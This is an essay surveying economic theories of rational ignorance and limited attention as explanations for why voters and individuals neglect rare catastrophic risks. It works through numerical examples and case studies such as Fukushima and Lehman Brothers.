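Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020) objects that there is no settled way to calculate the chance that one vote decides an election, and that supporters of voting pick one of the higher estimates. It also objects that supporters often assign a subjective value to the difference between the candidates instead of measuring it, which is a more serious problem for catastrophic risks.

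In Downs's theory, D is the difference between what the parties would do, not the size of the danger. If both parties would respond to a threat of extinction in the same way, Ruth has no reason to study the threat in order to vote, however large it is. Downs thought that people who see no difference between the parties' policies would judge the government on its record and vote for or against change in general, which is a poor way to demand a particular policy.

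The parties may also differ by less than the catastrophe example supposes. 80,000 Hours imagines that the chance of nuclear war over four years is 1 in 500 under one president and 1 in 1,000 under the other, that such a war would kill 80% of Americans, and that each American would pay $1 million to avoid dying in it. A vote for the safer candidate, with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, is then worth about $25,000 to all Americans together. If studying made Ruth 10 percentage points more likely to vote correctly, it would be worth $2,500 to them, and she would spend $1,000 on it only if she gave strangers at least two-fifths of the weight she gives herself. Valuing each life at $10 million instead would lower the required weight to one twenty-fifth. These sums leave out foreigners and later generations, so someone who cares about them has more reason to study.

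All of this assumes that the candidates would adopt different policies on the danger. If there is only a 1 in 20 chance that they would, the expected benefits to other people fall to a twentieth. The expected benefit of Ruth's studying falls from $15,000 to $750, which is less than the week costs her.

Whether the parties differ depends in turn on what voters know. Downs assumes that parties adopt policies only to win votes. If few voters know about a danger, neither party gains much by promising to reduce it, and voters who look for a difference between the parties won't find one. If it was rational to stay uninformed when the danger first appeared, this alone can keep it rational.

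80,000 Hours gives a more hopeful account, in which parties keep adjusting their positions to attract whichever groups turn out to vote. Ruth's vote would then have a good chance of moving every party very slightly towards people like her, rather than a tiny chance of deciding the election. 80,000 Hours thinks the expected value of her vote would be about the same on either account. If so, the closeness of the race matters less, and a voter in a safe state has more reason to learn about the issues than the chance of a tie suggests.

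### Can ignorant voters choose well together?

An electorate can still choose well even if each voter is right to learn very little, but this depends on how little they know. Suppose a million people vote between two options, and each independently has a 50.1% chance of picking the better one. The better option leads by 2,000 votes on average. Chance typically moves the lead by about 1,000 votes either way, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter has a 50.01% chance instead, the majority is right only 58% of the time.

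*Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli, 2003) models how much information voters would choose to acquire. Some voters always favour one option. The others, the "moderates", want whichever option suits the true state of the world, which they can't observe. Each moderate can acquire a private signal that is right with probability ½ + x, at a cost that rises with x. Moderates increase x until the cost of a little more accuracy equals its expected benefit, which depends on the chance that their vote decides the outcome. As the electorate grows, x falls towards zero, as Downs argued. But the number of signals also grows, and the majority's choice can become reliable if x falls more slowly than one over the square root of the number of voters.

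Whether the majority still chooses correctly depends on how much effort it takes to become slightly better informed. If even the smallest improvement takes real effort, nobody in a large enough electorate gathers any information, and the result is no better than a coin toss. If the first improvements take almost no effort and the effort then rises slowly enough, for example with the cube of a voter's improvement over a coin toss, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. In one such case with 1,001 voters, each voter has a 53% chance of being right, while the majority is wrong only 2% of the time.

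When the cost is proportional to x², the result falls in between. In Martinelli's example of this case, the majority's chance of being right is about 74%. By Martinelli's formula, that chance rises to about 96% if the election matters ten times as much. Downs's worry still applies in the original example, because the majority is wrong about a quarter of the time, while a single person deciding for everyone would acquire perfect information and never be wrong.

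Paying a little attention to the news probably takes almost no effort at first, as Martinelli argues. Voters who pick up some information without trying don't need to seek any out, and Downs thought all voters do pick some up this way. If that information gives each of them even a small fixed advantage over chance, the majority of a large enough electorate will almost certainly be right.

The requirement that voters' signals be independent is harder to meet. If a million people hear the same misleading report on the radio, their errors don't cancel out. Martinelli acknowledges that shared sources and conversations among voters would change the analysis. The signals must also be right more often than wrong, since a million voters who each had a 49.9% chance of being right would choose the worse option 98% of the time. And voters have to act on the very small chance that their vote will decide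 the election, because if they rounded it down to zero, they would learn nothing.

The model also predicts that large elections in which voters acquire information are almost always very close, because each moderate is barely more likely to be right than wrong. Many large elections aren't close, so something else must often move voters in the same direction.

Voters who know very little might choose well between having and not having a policy that reduces a catastrophic risk. But that policy would also have to be one of the two options on the ballot, and voters can't put it there by choosing between the options.

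### False beliefs that cost the believer nothing

Voters in Martinelli's model make random mistakes, but the economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that real voters make systematic ones, because they enjoy holding certain beliefs whether or not these are true. Under what he calls rational irrationality, people indulge a pleasant false belief more freely when it harms them less, and a false political belief does almost no harm to the individual voter who holds it. If Ruth is selfish and a false belief about the catastrophe leads her to vote for the wrong party, her expected loss is one cent, so even a few cents' worth of comfort would be enough for her to hold the belief.

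*No Free Lunch*, an economics textbook, illustrates Caplan's idea with the minimum wage. It argues that hardly anyone would advise a worker whose job is insecure to demand a raise, but many of the same people vote for politicians who promise to raise the minimum wage. They would suffer for a mistake about their own job but not for a mistaken vote. The example works only if minimum wages put low-skilled workers out of work, which economists dispute.

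Downs's voter would accept the truth if someone told her, but Caplan's might reject it even then, in which case the difficulty of getting information doesn't explain her ignorance. These two kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse. Somin writes that voters are unwilling to bear the "high psychological cost" of analysing political information objectively. Part of that cost may be the attention and effort needed to weigh evidence, and the rest may be the unpleasantness of finding out that one's side is wrong, which is a motive for not knowing.

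Altruistic voters are a problem for Caplan too. If Ruth gives strangers a twentieth of the weight she gives herself, a false belief that turned a correct vote into an incorrect one would cost her $150,000 in the catastrophe example, and few beliefs are pleasant enough to be worth that much. Caplan's explanation, like Downs's, works only if voters disregard most of the harm to other people or never think about it when they form their beliefs.

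Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people perceive risks, identifies a different private benefit of false beliefs. Ruth's opinion of climate change doesn't noticeably affect the climate, but it may affect how her friends and colleagues treat her. If everyone she depends on thinks the danger is exaggerated, she could lose their trust by agreeing with the scientists, while being wrong about the climate does her no harm. It therefore makes sense for her to believe what her group believes. When people in every group do this, the groups stay divided over a danger that threatens them all.

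In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested on about 1,500 American adults whether people are unconcerned because they find the science hard to follow. If so, those with the most scientific knowledge and skill with numbers should have been the most concerned. Instead, they were the most divided. More capable people were slightly more concerned if they held egalitarian and communal values, but less concerned if they favoured hierarchy and individualism.

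This is evidence that the effort of learning isn't the main reason for the disagreement, because the people who disagreed most should have found learning easiest. It is weaker evidence that people disagree because they want to fit in. Two people who are equally good with numbers can reach opposite conclusions because they trust different experts, even if neither cares what her friends think. Kahan's explanation also works only if opinions about the danger have become a sign of which group a person belongs to. If Ruth's friends have no view on a danger, she can't lose their trust by worrying about it.

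## How does limited attention treat rare disasters?

Downs's voter goes without political information because finding it takes time, but people also ignore information they could find almost instantly. Anyone with an internet connection could check interest rates every day and adjust a bank balance to match. Most people don't, as Matějka and Sims (2011) point out in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*.

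Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, argues that even free information takes capacity to absorb. He treats a person as a communication channel, like a modem, that can carry only so much information per second. Attention given to prices or the weather leaves less for the chance of a flood. A person therefore chooses what to notice and how precisely, and acts on imprecise information about the rest.

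Sims separates this cost from the cost of investigation, which arises when nobody has the answer yet and someone must run a survey or clinical trial to get it. He thinks the units of information theory are a poor measure of what investigation costs. A drug trial and a step outside to check for rain yield the same amount of information if yes and no are equally likely beforehand, but the trial costs far more. For some questions about disasters, a forecast already exists and Ruth only has to take it in. But if nobody knows whether a new danger is real, more attention won't help her find out.

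### How much is there to learn about a rare event?

Sims measures information with entropy, a concept from the mathematician Claude Shannon. Entropy is the amount a person would learn, on average, by finding out the answer to a question:

$$H(\theta) = -\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,\log_2 P(\theta)$$

Learning that something with probability P has happened gives −log₂P bits of information. The entropy of θ, the state of the world, is the average of this over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, learning that it has happened gives Ruth 3.3 bits, but learning that it hasn't gives her only 0.15, because she already expected that. The average is 0.47 bits. For a disaster with a 1% chance, it is 0.08 bits, so on average Ruth has less to learn about the rarer disaster, although it would surprise her more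 if it happened.

The answer to a yes-or-no question can contain less than one bit of information. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, interpret the cost of information as the number of yes-or-no questions a person would need to ask on average. Suppose Ruth watches over 100 dams, each with an independent 1% chance of failing. Instead of asking about each dam in turn, she can save time by asking whether any of the first fifty has failed. With well-chosen questions, she would need only eight or nine on average, less than a tenth of a question per dam.

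Most signals remove only part of the uncertainty. Mutual information is the expected fall in entropy from seeing a signal s:

$$I(\theta;s) = H(\theta) - E\big[H(\theta\mid s)\big]$$

The warning is right 80% of the time, and the disaster has a 10% chance. If no alarm sounds, the chance falls below 3% and the entropy to 0.18 bits. An alarm raises the chance to 31% and the entropy to 0.89 bits, so Ruth becomes less certain than she was. Weighted by the probability of each case, the average entropy is 0.36 bits, so the warning carries about 0.10 bits of information, compared with 0.47 for a perfect forecast.

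### Options that a person never considers

In the usual version of the theory, a person chooses both what to learn and what to do, so as to maximise

$$E[u(a,\theta)] - \lambda\, I(a;\theta)$$

Here u is the payoff, as before, and λ is the cost of a unit of attention. The formula uses the mutual information between the state and her action, rather than between the state and her signal. Matějka and McKay show that this makes no difference for someone who chooses well, because distinguishing two signals that lead to the same action would waste effort.

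They also work out how such a person behaves. Her chance of taking action a when the state is θ is

$$P(a\mid\theta)=\frac{P(a)\,e^{u(a,\theta)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{u(b,\theta)/\lambda}}$$

P(a) is her chance of taking the action, averaged over all states. It reflects how good the action looked before she learned anything. If λ, the cost of attention, is close to zero, the exponential terms dominate and she nearly always takes the best action for the actual state. If λ is very high, she takes whatever looked best beforehand. In between, she makes mistakes, but she makes the more harmful ones less often. Only the ratio of payoffs to λ matters, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving λ.

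P(a) can also be zero, in which case she never takes the action, even in states where it would have been excellent. The test for this comes from the economists Caplin, Dean and Leahy, and Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, sets it out. When the alternative is to do nothing, a person never considers an option if

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,e^{\text{gain}(\theta)/\lambda}\;\leq\;1$$

where the gain is what the option would add to her payoff in that state. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, extends the choice rule and the test to choices with any number of options, such as how much protection to buy.

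In the earlier example, Ruth can pay 5 for protection against a 10% chance of losing 100. Suppose the protection removes a fifth of the loss. Buying it then gains her 15 if the disaster comes and loses her 5 if it doesn't, an expected loss of 3, so without further information she doesn't buy it. A perfect forecast would be worth 1.5 to her.

If λ is 10, the sum is 0.1 × 4.48 + 0.9 × 0.61, or 0.994. This is just below 1, so Ruth never buys protection and pays no attention to whether the disaster is coming. If λ is 5, the sum is 2.34 and she does pay attention, though not enough to be certain. She takes in about 0.18 of the 0.47 bits, protects herself in 72% of the cases where the disaster comes, and buys protection needlessly in 4% of the others. This gains her 0.87 on average, of which the attention uses up 0.63. (The exponentials require natural logarithms, so λ is the cost of about 1.44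 bits.)

A person facing several dangers may ignore some of them entirely. Dean analyses a choice among options of which exactly one is good, and shows that people consider only the options likely enough to be the good one and learn nothing about the quality of the rest. Suppose one of four dangers will strike Ruth's town, with chances of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. She can prepare for only one, and gains 10 if she picks correctly. When λ is 10, she considers only the two most likely dangers. When λ is 5, she also considers the third, and when λ is 2, she considers all four.

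Ruth would consider the least likely danger sooner if more depended on it. By the same test, she would consider it even at a λ of 10 if preparing for it correctly gained her more than about 21. That is only about twice the gain from preparing for the most likely danger, which is ten times as likely to strike.

### Does rarity lead to neglect?

If the stakes stay the same, people stop considering a danger once it becomes rare enough. With the original payoffs and a λ of 5, Ruth stops thinking about protection once the chance of disaster falls below about 3%. But catastrophes are rare dangers with unusually high stakes, and the theory supports paying attention to them more than one might expect.

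When the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 1%, the value of a perfect forecast falls to a tenth, from 1.5 to 0.15. The attention needed for that forecast, measured by entropy, falls to about a sixth. From 1% to 0.1%, the value falls to a tenth again and the entropy to a seventh. The attention needed therefore falls almost as fast as the benefit, and a moderately larger gain from protection can make up the difference. But an article takes as long to read whether the danger it describes has a 10% chance or a one-in-a-million chance.

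The table shows, for each kind of cost, how much Ruth would have to gain from protection in a disaster before she gave the risk any attention. Protection still loses her 5 if no disaster comes. The middle column uses Shannon's measure with a λ of 10. In the last column, she can find out whether a disaster is coming only through a fixed effort equivalent to losing 1.5.

| Chance of disaster | Gain needed with Shannon's cost | Gain needed with a fixed cost of 1.5 |
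|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.1 | 15 |
| 1% | 37 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 1,500 |
| 1 in a million | 129 | 1.5 million |

If protection removes a fifth of the loss, a disaster would have to cause a total loss of about 101 to get Ruth's attention at a 10% chance, and about 669 at one in a million. A disaster that is a hundred thousand times less likely can therefore still get her attention if it is seven times as bad. With the fixed cost, it would have to be about 75,000 times as bad.

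Under Shannon's formula, watching for a rare event takes very little attention because the signal is almost always "nothing has happened". The formula suits a smoke alarm, which its owner can forget about until it goes off, but not a danger that Ruth must study before she can know what an alarm would look like. Her article is therefore closer to the last column. If limited attention explains why people neglect rare catastrophes, much of the explanation is probably that people have to learn about them in large pieces, which Shannon's formula leaves out.

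Matějka and Sims give an example in which it is never rational to ignore extreme events completely. A person has to guess a quantity, and her loss is the square of her error. If the quantity follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, she gathers no information once λ exceeds twice the variance. But if it follows a Cauchy distribution, extreme values are common enough to make the variance infinite. Her average loss from guessing blindly would then be infinite too, so she gathers some information however large λ is.

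She can avoid this with a crude signal that shows only which of several wide bands contains the quantity. Widening the bands makes the middle one the answer more often, so the signal carries less information. She can make the effort of getting the signal as close to zero as she likes and still keep her expected loss finite. By this logic, someone facing a danger with no upper limit to the damage should keep at least a rough watch for the worst cases, however much effort attention takes. But the example assumes that she can fully correct for whatever she learns, which is rarely true of a catastrophe.

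### Preparing for an emergency that may never come

So far Ruth has had time to act after learning that a disaster was coming. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2014), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, study emergencies that leave little time to think, so people have to plan in advance. In their model, tomorrow will be either normal or unusual. Today each person decides what she would do in each case, without knowing exactly which action would be best. The further her action is from the best one, the more she loses.

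She can work out better plans by thinking, but she has a fixed number of bits to divide between the two cases. Each bit she spends on a case cuts her expected loss there to a quarter. Another bit therefore helps most wherever the expected loss, multiplied by the probability of the case, is larger. She moves her attention towards that case until the two products are equal:

$$p_{\text{unusual}} \times L_{\text{unusual}} \;=\; p_{\text{normal}} \times L_{\text{normal}}$$

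L is her expected loss in that case from not taking the best action. If normal times have a probability of 99% and her expected loss in them is 1, her expected loss in unusual times will be 99.

Suppose that if she did no thinking, Ruth would lose 1,000 on average in normal times and the same in unusual times. She has five bits of attention to divide between them, and devotes 4.2 to normal times and 0.8 to unusual times. Her expected loss falls to about 3 in normal times but only to about 311 in unusual times, which is 99 times as much. With fewer than about 3.3 bits, she would devote them all to normal times and have no plan for an emergency.

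Larger potential losses attract more attention but don't change this ratio. If Ruth would lose 99,000 by going without a plan in unusual times, she would divide her five bits equally, and her expected losses would be about 31 in usual times and 3,100 in unusual times. Someone who divides her attention as well as possible can therefore make good decisions every day and still be badly unprepared for an emergency, though her preparation will look poor only after the emergency has happened.

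L also leaves out any harm that Ruth couldn't have prevented, so low efficacy leads to neglect here as well. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt assume that all the information needed for a good plan already exists and that carrying out the plan costs nothing. Where nobody has worked out what to do, or preparation needs expensive equipment, inattention is only part of the problem.

They find that people prepare even less if what they know about normal times doesn't apply to the emergency. When the best actions in the two cases are correlated, thinking about one also improves the plan for the other, but a weak correlation helps very little. By understanding normal times perfectly, Ruth could remove a share of her uncertainty about the emergency equal to the square of the correlation, which is 81% for a correlation of 0.9 but only 9% for a correlation of 0.3.

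Limited liability, a limit on how much a person or company can lose, also reduces preparation. Suppose a company is worth 100 and a mistake in an emergency would do 1,000 worth of damage. If planning would reduce the damage to 500, the company would still lose everything, so the plan is worth nothing to its owners. The limit may be the same in normal times, but it matters more in emergencies, because people have thought less about them and make larger mistakes. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt prove this for cases in which a mistake of a given size does equal damage in both situations and the limit isn't too generous. Individuals face a similar limit in any catastrophe that kills them, since they can't lose more than their own lives however many others die.

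Finally, when people benefit from doing what others do, they have less reason to prepare if others are unprepared. They have more reason to prepare if they benefit from doing the opposite. In an earlier version of the paper, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt suggest that managers face milder consequences if their company fails when others are failing too. They note that in 2010, 14 of 15 leading American and European banks had a chief executive who had held that job, or another high position in the bank, before the crash of September 2008. They add that academics prefer topics that other academics work on because more people will be interested in the results.

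The effect can be large. Suppose again that Ruth has five bits of attention, that unusual times have a 1% chance, and that mistakes do equal harm in normal and unusual times. If her best action doesn't depend on other people, she gives 0.8 bits to unusual times. If it depends equally on what others do and on the circumstances, she gives 0.6. If what others do has a weight of 90%, she gives none. When this weight is high, a small change in the probability of unusual times can also greatly change how much attention people give them, because each person responds to everyone else's response.

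Maćkowiak and Wiederholt then let people learn the probability from experience. Suppose the true chance of an emergency is 1% in each period, and people start with the right estimate. In their example, a hundred quiet periods reduce the estimate to 0.5%, so people prepare less. A run that long happens more than a third of the time. When the emergency comes, the estimate doubles at once and attention returns, but this correction can't happen if nobody survives.

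### Fukushima, Lehman Brothers and Greece

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt apply the model to three emergencies, including the accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power supply, and a tsunami knocked out all but one of its emergency diesel generators. Workers had to vent a reactor to prevent an explosion, but the emergency manual didn't explain how to do this without electricity. They improvised through the night. The pressure began to fall the next afternoon, but soon afterwards a hydrogen explosion destroyed the reactor building.

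The model's explanation is that such an accident was unlikely, that the plant's managers faced limited liability, and that running a plant well from day to day teaches people little about running one without power. The danger was already known. An earthquake in 869 had sent a tsunami more than two miles inland in the same region, and a safety commission discussed it in June 2009 with several officials of the plant's owner, Tepco, present.

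The other two cases are financial. Before the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, American officials spent nearly a whole weekend planning its sale and little time planning what to do if nobody would buy it without a large amount of public money. European officials spent the months before May 2010 working out the terms of a loan to Greece and, as far as Maćkowiak and Wiederholt know, made no plans for an orderly default. Governments later changed course in both cases. Prices of insurance against default had implied a yearly chance of default of about 3% for Lehman in its last thirteen months, and about the same for Greece between Lehman's collapse and the loan.

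A 3% chance is too high for low probability to be the whole explanation. If officials were as unsure what to do in a collapse as in normal times, the model implies that they should have given a collapse half their attention once mistakes in it were about 32 times as harmful as mistakes in normal times. The failure of a large bank, which could bring down others, probably meets that condition. The explanation for Lehman therefore depends heavily on the assumption that officials bore only a small part of the harm from their mistakes, for which Maćkowiak and Wiederholt give no direct evidence.

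The cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt chose events they already knew people had been unprepared for, and they don't compare these with emergencies people had planned for well. They also concede that nobody can be certain what the best decision about Lehman would have been.

*Lack of preparation for rare events* (2018), the published version of the paper, describes people in such crises as "consciously unprepared". Fukushima is consistent with this, since officials had heard about the earlier tsunami. But they may also have thought about the risk and judged it too remote, or preferred not to dwell on a finding that would have been expensive to act on.

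### When would society want more preparation?

Being unprepared for a disaster doesn't prove that people should have prepared more. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt imagine a planner who can tell people how to divide their attention but can't give them more. If people bear all the consequences of their own mistakes and don't affect each other, the planner would change nothing. Thinking more about emergencies would make people's decisions in normal times worse, and they already balance the two correctly.

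Limited liability changes this, provided that someone else bears the losses above the limit. The company worth 100 ignores a plan that would prevent 500 of damage, but the planner counts the damage and wants the company to think more about emergencies. A law requiring nuclear plants to have a detailed plan for a tsunami could then make society better off. The argument is stronger for a catastrophe that would harm millions of people, because almost all of the loss falls on people other than the one deciding whether to prepare.

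When people's best actions depend on each other, the planner might want either more preparation or less. If Ruth prepares well, her action fits the circumstances better, which can benefit others. But her action also becomes harder to predict, and others have to predict it to choose their own. Which effect is larger depends on the payoffs. So even if people neglect a danger partly because others do, they aren't necessarily neglecting it too much.

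### Which policies do inattentive voters notice?

Governments can require the preparation that individuals neglect, but elected governments respond to what voters notice. *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters* (Matějka and Tabellini, 2021) models two candidates who care only about winning. Each announces a platform with several policies, and voters decide how closely to follow each policy. Because details can change during a campaign, voters can only roughly predict the platforms.

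Voters pay most attention to policies where a small departure from what they expect would matter most. Suppose a voter's loss is the square of the distance between a policy and her ideal. Like everyone else, she wants to spend 100 on flood defences, and she expects both candidates to promise about that much. If one promises 99, her loss is only 1. She would also like a subsidy of 50 for her own industry, but because everyone else opposes it, she expects only 20. If a candidate offers 19, her loss rises from 900 to 961. She therefore pays close attention to the subsidy and little to flood defences.

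A candidate who spends slightly less on flood defences loses few votes, because few people notice, and can win others by spending the money on subsidies that the recipients will notice. Matějka and Tabellini conclude that governments therefore spend too little on public goods that benefit everyone and too much on favours for particular groups, even though a different mix could make every group better off. More detailed information worsens this imbalance, because it helps people follow only the policies that affect them most.

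Protection against a catastrophe is a public good, so the theory suggests that voters would neglect it even if they all wanted it, provided they expected the candidates to come close to the right policy. Someone who thinks both candidates would do far too little has more reason to pay attention, as does someone for whom even a small shortfall could be disastrous. The theory also implies that a danger would get more attention if people disagreed sharply about what to do. Matějka and Tabellini support this with American survey data, in which people with more extreme views report following politics more closely. But following politics could also make people's views more extreme.

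The theory doesn't solve Downs's problem, because Matějka and Tabellini assume that voters pay attention as if their own votes would decide the election. They suggest that people want to vote for the right candidate out of duty, or to tell others about it. If voters cared only about affecting the result, the cost of attention would in effect be divided by the tiny chance of doing so, and Downs's conclusion would return.

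Voters learn some things about politics that don't affect their vote. Matějka and Tabellini cite surveys from the 1992 American presidential campaign in which 85% of respondents knew that President Bush had a dog called Millie, while only 15% knew that both he and Bill Clinton supported the death penalty. They account for this by subtracting the entertainment value of information from its cost. Voters may therefore give more attention to a danger that makes a good story than to an equally serious one that is dull to read about, even if they could do more about the dull one.

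## Can a person decide to ignore a danger before examining it?

In the examples so far, Ruth knew the chance of disaster, the size of the loss and how much of it she could prevent. She needs the same three estimates to judge that a danger isn't worth studying. But people usually get such estimates by studying the danger. If she scrolls past an article on a subject she has never read about, she must be relying on a first impression.

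### Thinking about how much to think

Ruth could spend a few minutes considering whether the article deserves an hour. Those minutes have other uses too, so she might ask whether to spend them, and then whether that question is worth her time. The economist Miles Kimball, in Supply Side Liberal's *Cognitive Economics*, credits John Conlisk with emphasising this infinite regress. Kimball adds that deciding how long to think about a choice is almost always harder than the choice itself. So economists who believe that Ruth chooses imperfectly because thinking takes time and effort can't just assume that she solves this harder problem perfectly.

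Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, describes a man who can take either $100 or a prize worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. He has all the information he needs, but he may be unable to work out the answer. He could try a computer or buy a book of algorithms, but he doesn't know how well these would work. Lipman adds such options to the description of the man's choice, then the ways of choosing among them, and so on. If a modeller continues long enough (which may mean going beyond any finite number of steps), the description stops changing because it already includes every way of thinking further. Only the modeller goes through these steps, while the man takes whichever option looks best to him.

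Lipman's proof shows that economists can assume, without contradiction, that people choose what they see as the best way of deciding. But the model starts with how good each option looks before any thought, which Lipman calls a "primitive, gut-level view". It doesn't explain where this view comes from, and it allows the view to be quite wrong. Sims's theory of rational inattention also starts with probabilities that a person already holds. Both theories describe how she would divide her attention given her beliefs, but neither shows whether she had good reason for those beliefs.

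The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, doubts that the later steps are very relevant to the problems people face, because each step takes much more thought than the one before and further steps soon add little. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, notes that people stop after a few steps in daily life and asks what makes it rational to stop.

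Part of the answer may be that less is at stake at each step. Suppose reading the article takes Ruth 1 unit of effort, and she thinks there is a 10% chance it contains something she can use, which would be worth 6 units to her. She wouldn't read it straight away, because the expected benefit is only 0.6. But a skim takes 0.05 units and would show her whether the article is useful. Skimming is worth 0.45 to her (a 10% chance of a net gain of 5, minus the effort of skimming). Thinking about whether to skim could save her at most 0.05, so she may as well skim.

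This works only if her 10% is roughly right. If her gut feeling is 0.5%, she expects to gain only 0.025 from a skim, which is too little to justify skimming, so she scrolls on. If the chance is really 10%, she has lost 0.45, and because she never looked, she doesn't find out. A person can therefore sensibly decide to ignore a danger before examining it, but how good that decision is depends on how accurate their first impression was.

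### Do people know that there is something to learn?

Ruth at least has an impression of the article, but Friedman argues that most voters have no idea what information they lack. He writes in Cato Unbound that most also don't know how unlikely one vote is to decide an election. He cites Somin's own book, which reports that 70% of American voters think their votes "really matter", and a survey in which 89% said that influencing government policy was a very or somewhat important reason for voting. In every political science course he has taught, at most one or two students had heard that a single vote may not be decisive.

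Friedman also cites a Pew poll from July 2012, four months before the presidential election. 90% of respondents said they already knew enough about Barack Obama to decide how to vote, and 69% said the same of his opponent, Mitt Romney. Friedman concludes that voters don't choose to be ignorant. He argues that they believe they already know enough because they think society is simple, and that its real complexity is an "unknown unknown" to them. He calls this "radical ignorance", a term from the Austrian school of economics, in *Rational Ignorance Can't Explain Voter Behavior* (Cato Unbound, 2013).

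In an article that Gibbons discusses, Friedman and the economist Anthony Evans distinguish searching for information from browsing. Someone who searches already has a question and some idea of what the answer is worth, like a traveller looking for the cheapest flight. Someone who browses comes across things she wasn't looking for and learns what they are worth only afterwards. Only the searcher can judge in advance whether the information is worth getting. *In Defense of Ignorance* draws a similar distinction and concludes that probabilities can't fully capture the effects of imperfect knowledge. The formula for the value of information has this limitation too, because it includes only the possibilities a person has thought of, and so leaves out any danger that has never occurred to Ruth.

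The polls are weaker evidence than Friedman suggests. A voter who knows her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election can still say it really matters, if she cares about the 300 million people it might affect. She can also say she knows enough, meaning enough for a decision that will probably change nothing. Somin gives an example of this in *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (Cato Unbound, 2013). He is content to call *The Hunger Games* probably the best film of 2012 without having seen most of its competitors, but he would study the question much more carefully if he alone were awarding the Oscar.

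Friedman calls the fact that people don't vote at random an "airtight falsification" of rational ignorance. He argues that anyone who prefers one candidate must think she knows enough to choose, so she can't have deliberately learned too little by her own standards. But a voter who thinks she is 60% likely to be right has good reason to vote for her favourite instead of tossing a coin, and she may also know that a week of study would raise that to 70%. She knows enough to have a preference, but less than she would want to know if the choice were hers alone.

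Somin's best evidence against radical ignorance is that people don't know even basic facts about issues they care about. In 2010, two-thirds of Americans didn't know that the economy had grown over the previous year, although most called the economy the most important issue in the election. Whether it was growing was obviously relevant, so Somin calls this a "known unknown". In *Three Concluding Points on Rational Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2013), Friedman replies that a voter who has heard about unemployment may believe he already knows that the economy is shrinking. I think Friedman is right that such a voter isn't choosing ignorance. But he isn't unaware of the question either, since he has a wrong answer to it.

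Friedman also argues that if ignorance were rational, it should have fallen as the internet made information easier to get. Somin argues that political knowledge has barely changed for decades, even though education and the internet have made it much harder to overlook how much there is to know. This lack of change can't refute both theories, and Sims's theory explains it fairly easily, because the internet has made articles easier to find but hasn't shortened the hour Ruth needs to read one.

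Somin proposes a better test, a small committee that chooses the next president. He thinks most people would study much harder if they sat on it, because each vote would be more likely to decide the outcome. Friedman agrees, but thinks the reason would be that they had to explain their views to the other members. Somin points out in Cato Unbound that jurors don't have to explain their votes, and that people research cars and laptops without having to explain their choices to anyone. Neither cites an experiment that separates the two motives.

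Gibbons, who thinks both theories are needed, suggests that rational ignorance is common where people keep hearing that the information exists. For example, someone who overhears colleagues discussing a candidate's economic plan knows she could look it up, but chooses not to. Radical ignorance is more likely for obscure subjects.

By this standard, Ruth is no longer radically ignorant of a danger once she has understood a headline about it. But she may still be radically ignorant of what the article contains. If it describes a useful measure that has never occurred to her, she will underestimate how much she can do about the danger, and the article will seem less worth reading than it is. She may then make a seemingly rational decision to ignore the danger because she is radically ignorant of what can be done.

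Somin thinks radical ignorance is an easier problem than rational ignorance, because people who don't know they are missing something may start learning once someone tells them, as many smokers quit after health warnings. Someone who is rationally ignorant has already noticed the information and decided it isn't worth her time, so she would need a better reason to learn it.

### Can habits do the calculation?

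If, as Gibbons argues, people can respond to incentives without deliberating, Ruth's habit of skipping alarming articles may substitute for a calculation. But this works only if her mistakes have consequences that she notices. Friedman observes that consumers learn to do research by regretting purchases they made without it, or by hearing about other people's regrets. He doubts that people can learn such clear lessons from politics, since even professionals disagree about whether a policy failed. People can learn even less from rare catastrophes. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, someone who ignores it for thirty years has a 74% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, just as if the danger didn't exist.

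Her habit also reflects how useful alarming articles usually are, and this article may be an exception. Unconscious responses to incentives can therefore explain why people ignore most warnings, which may well be sensible, but they are much weaker evidence that it is sensible to ignore a particular warning.

### Cheap ways to screen dangers

Nobody can investigate every warning, so people need a rule for choosing among them. Such rules don't fully avoid the regress because, as Gibbons points out, finding out which shortcuts are reliable takes time.

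Suppose Ruth sees 1,000 alarming headlines in a year, and ten of the articles are worth an hour of reading. If she skims the headlines and picks out nine of those ten, along with 5% of the others, she reads about 59 articles instead of 1,000 and misses one that matters. She might find that one too if she read more, but she would also waste more hours on false alarms.

Thorstad explains how a good rule can lead to a bad choice. A traveller who books the first hotel room that meets all her requirements avoids a lot of searching, but she may reject an excellent, cheaper room because it is six miles from her conference and her limit is five. Thorstad would say that her way of deciding was rational but the booking was not. Similarly, Ruth may have a sensible rule for headlines and still be making a serious mistake about one of them.

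Skimming is reasonable when important dangers look different from trivial ones, or when they appear in the news repeatedly. If Ruth has a 30% chance of noticing a real danger each time it makes a headline, she has a 97% chance of noticing it within ten headlines. This calculation assumes that each headline gives her a fresh chance, so ten headlines help no more than one if she mistakes them all for film reviews.

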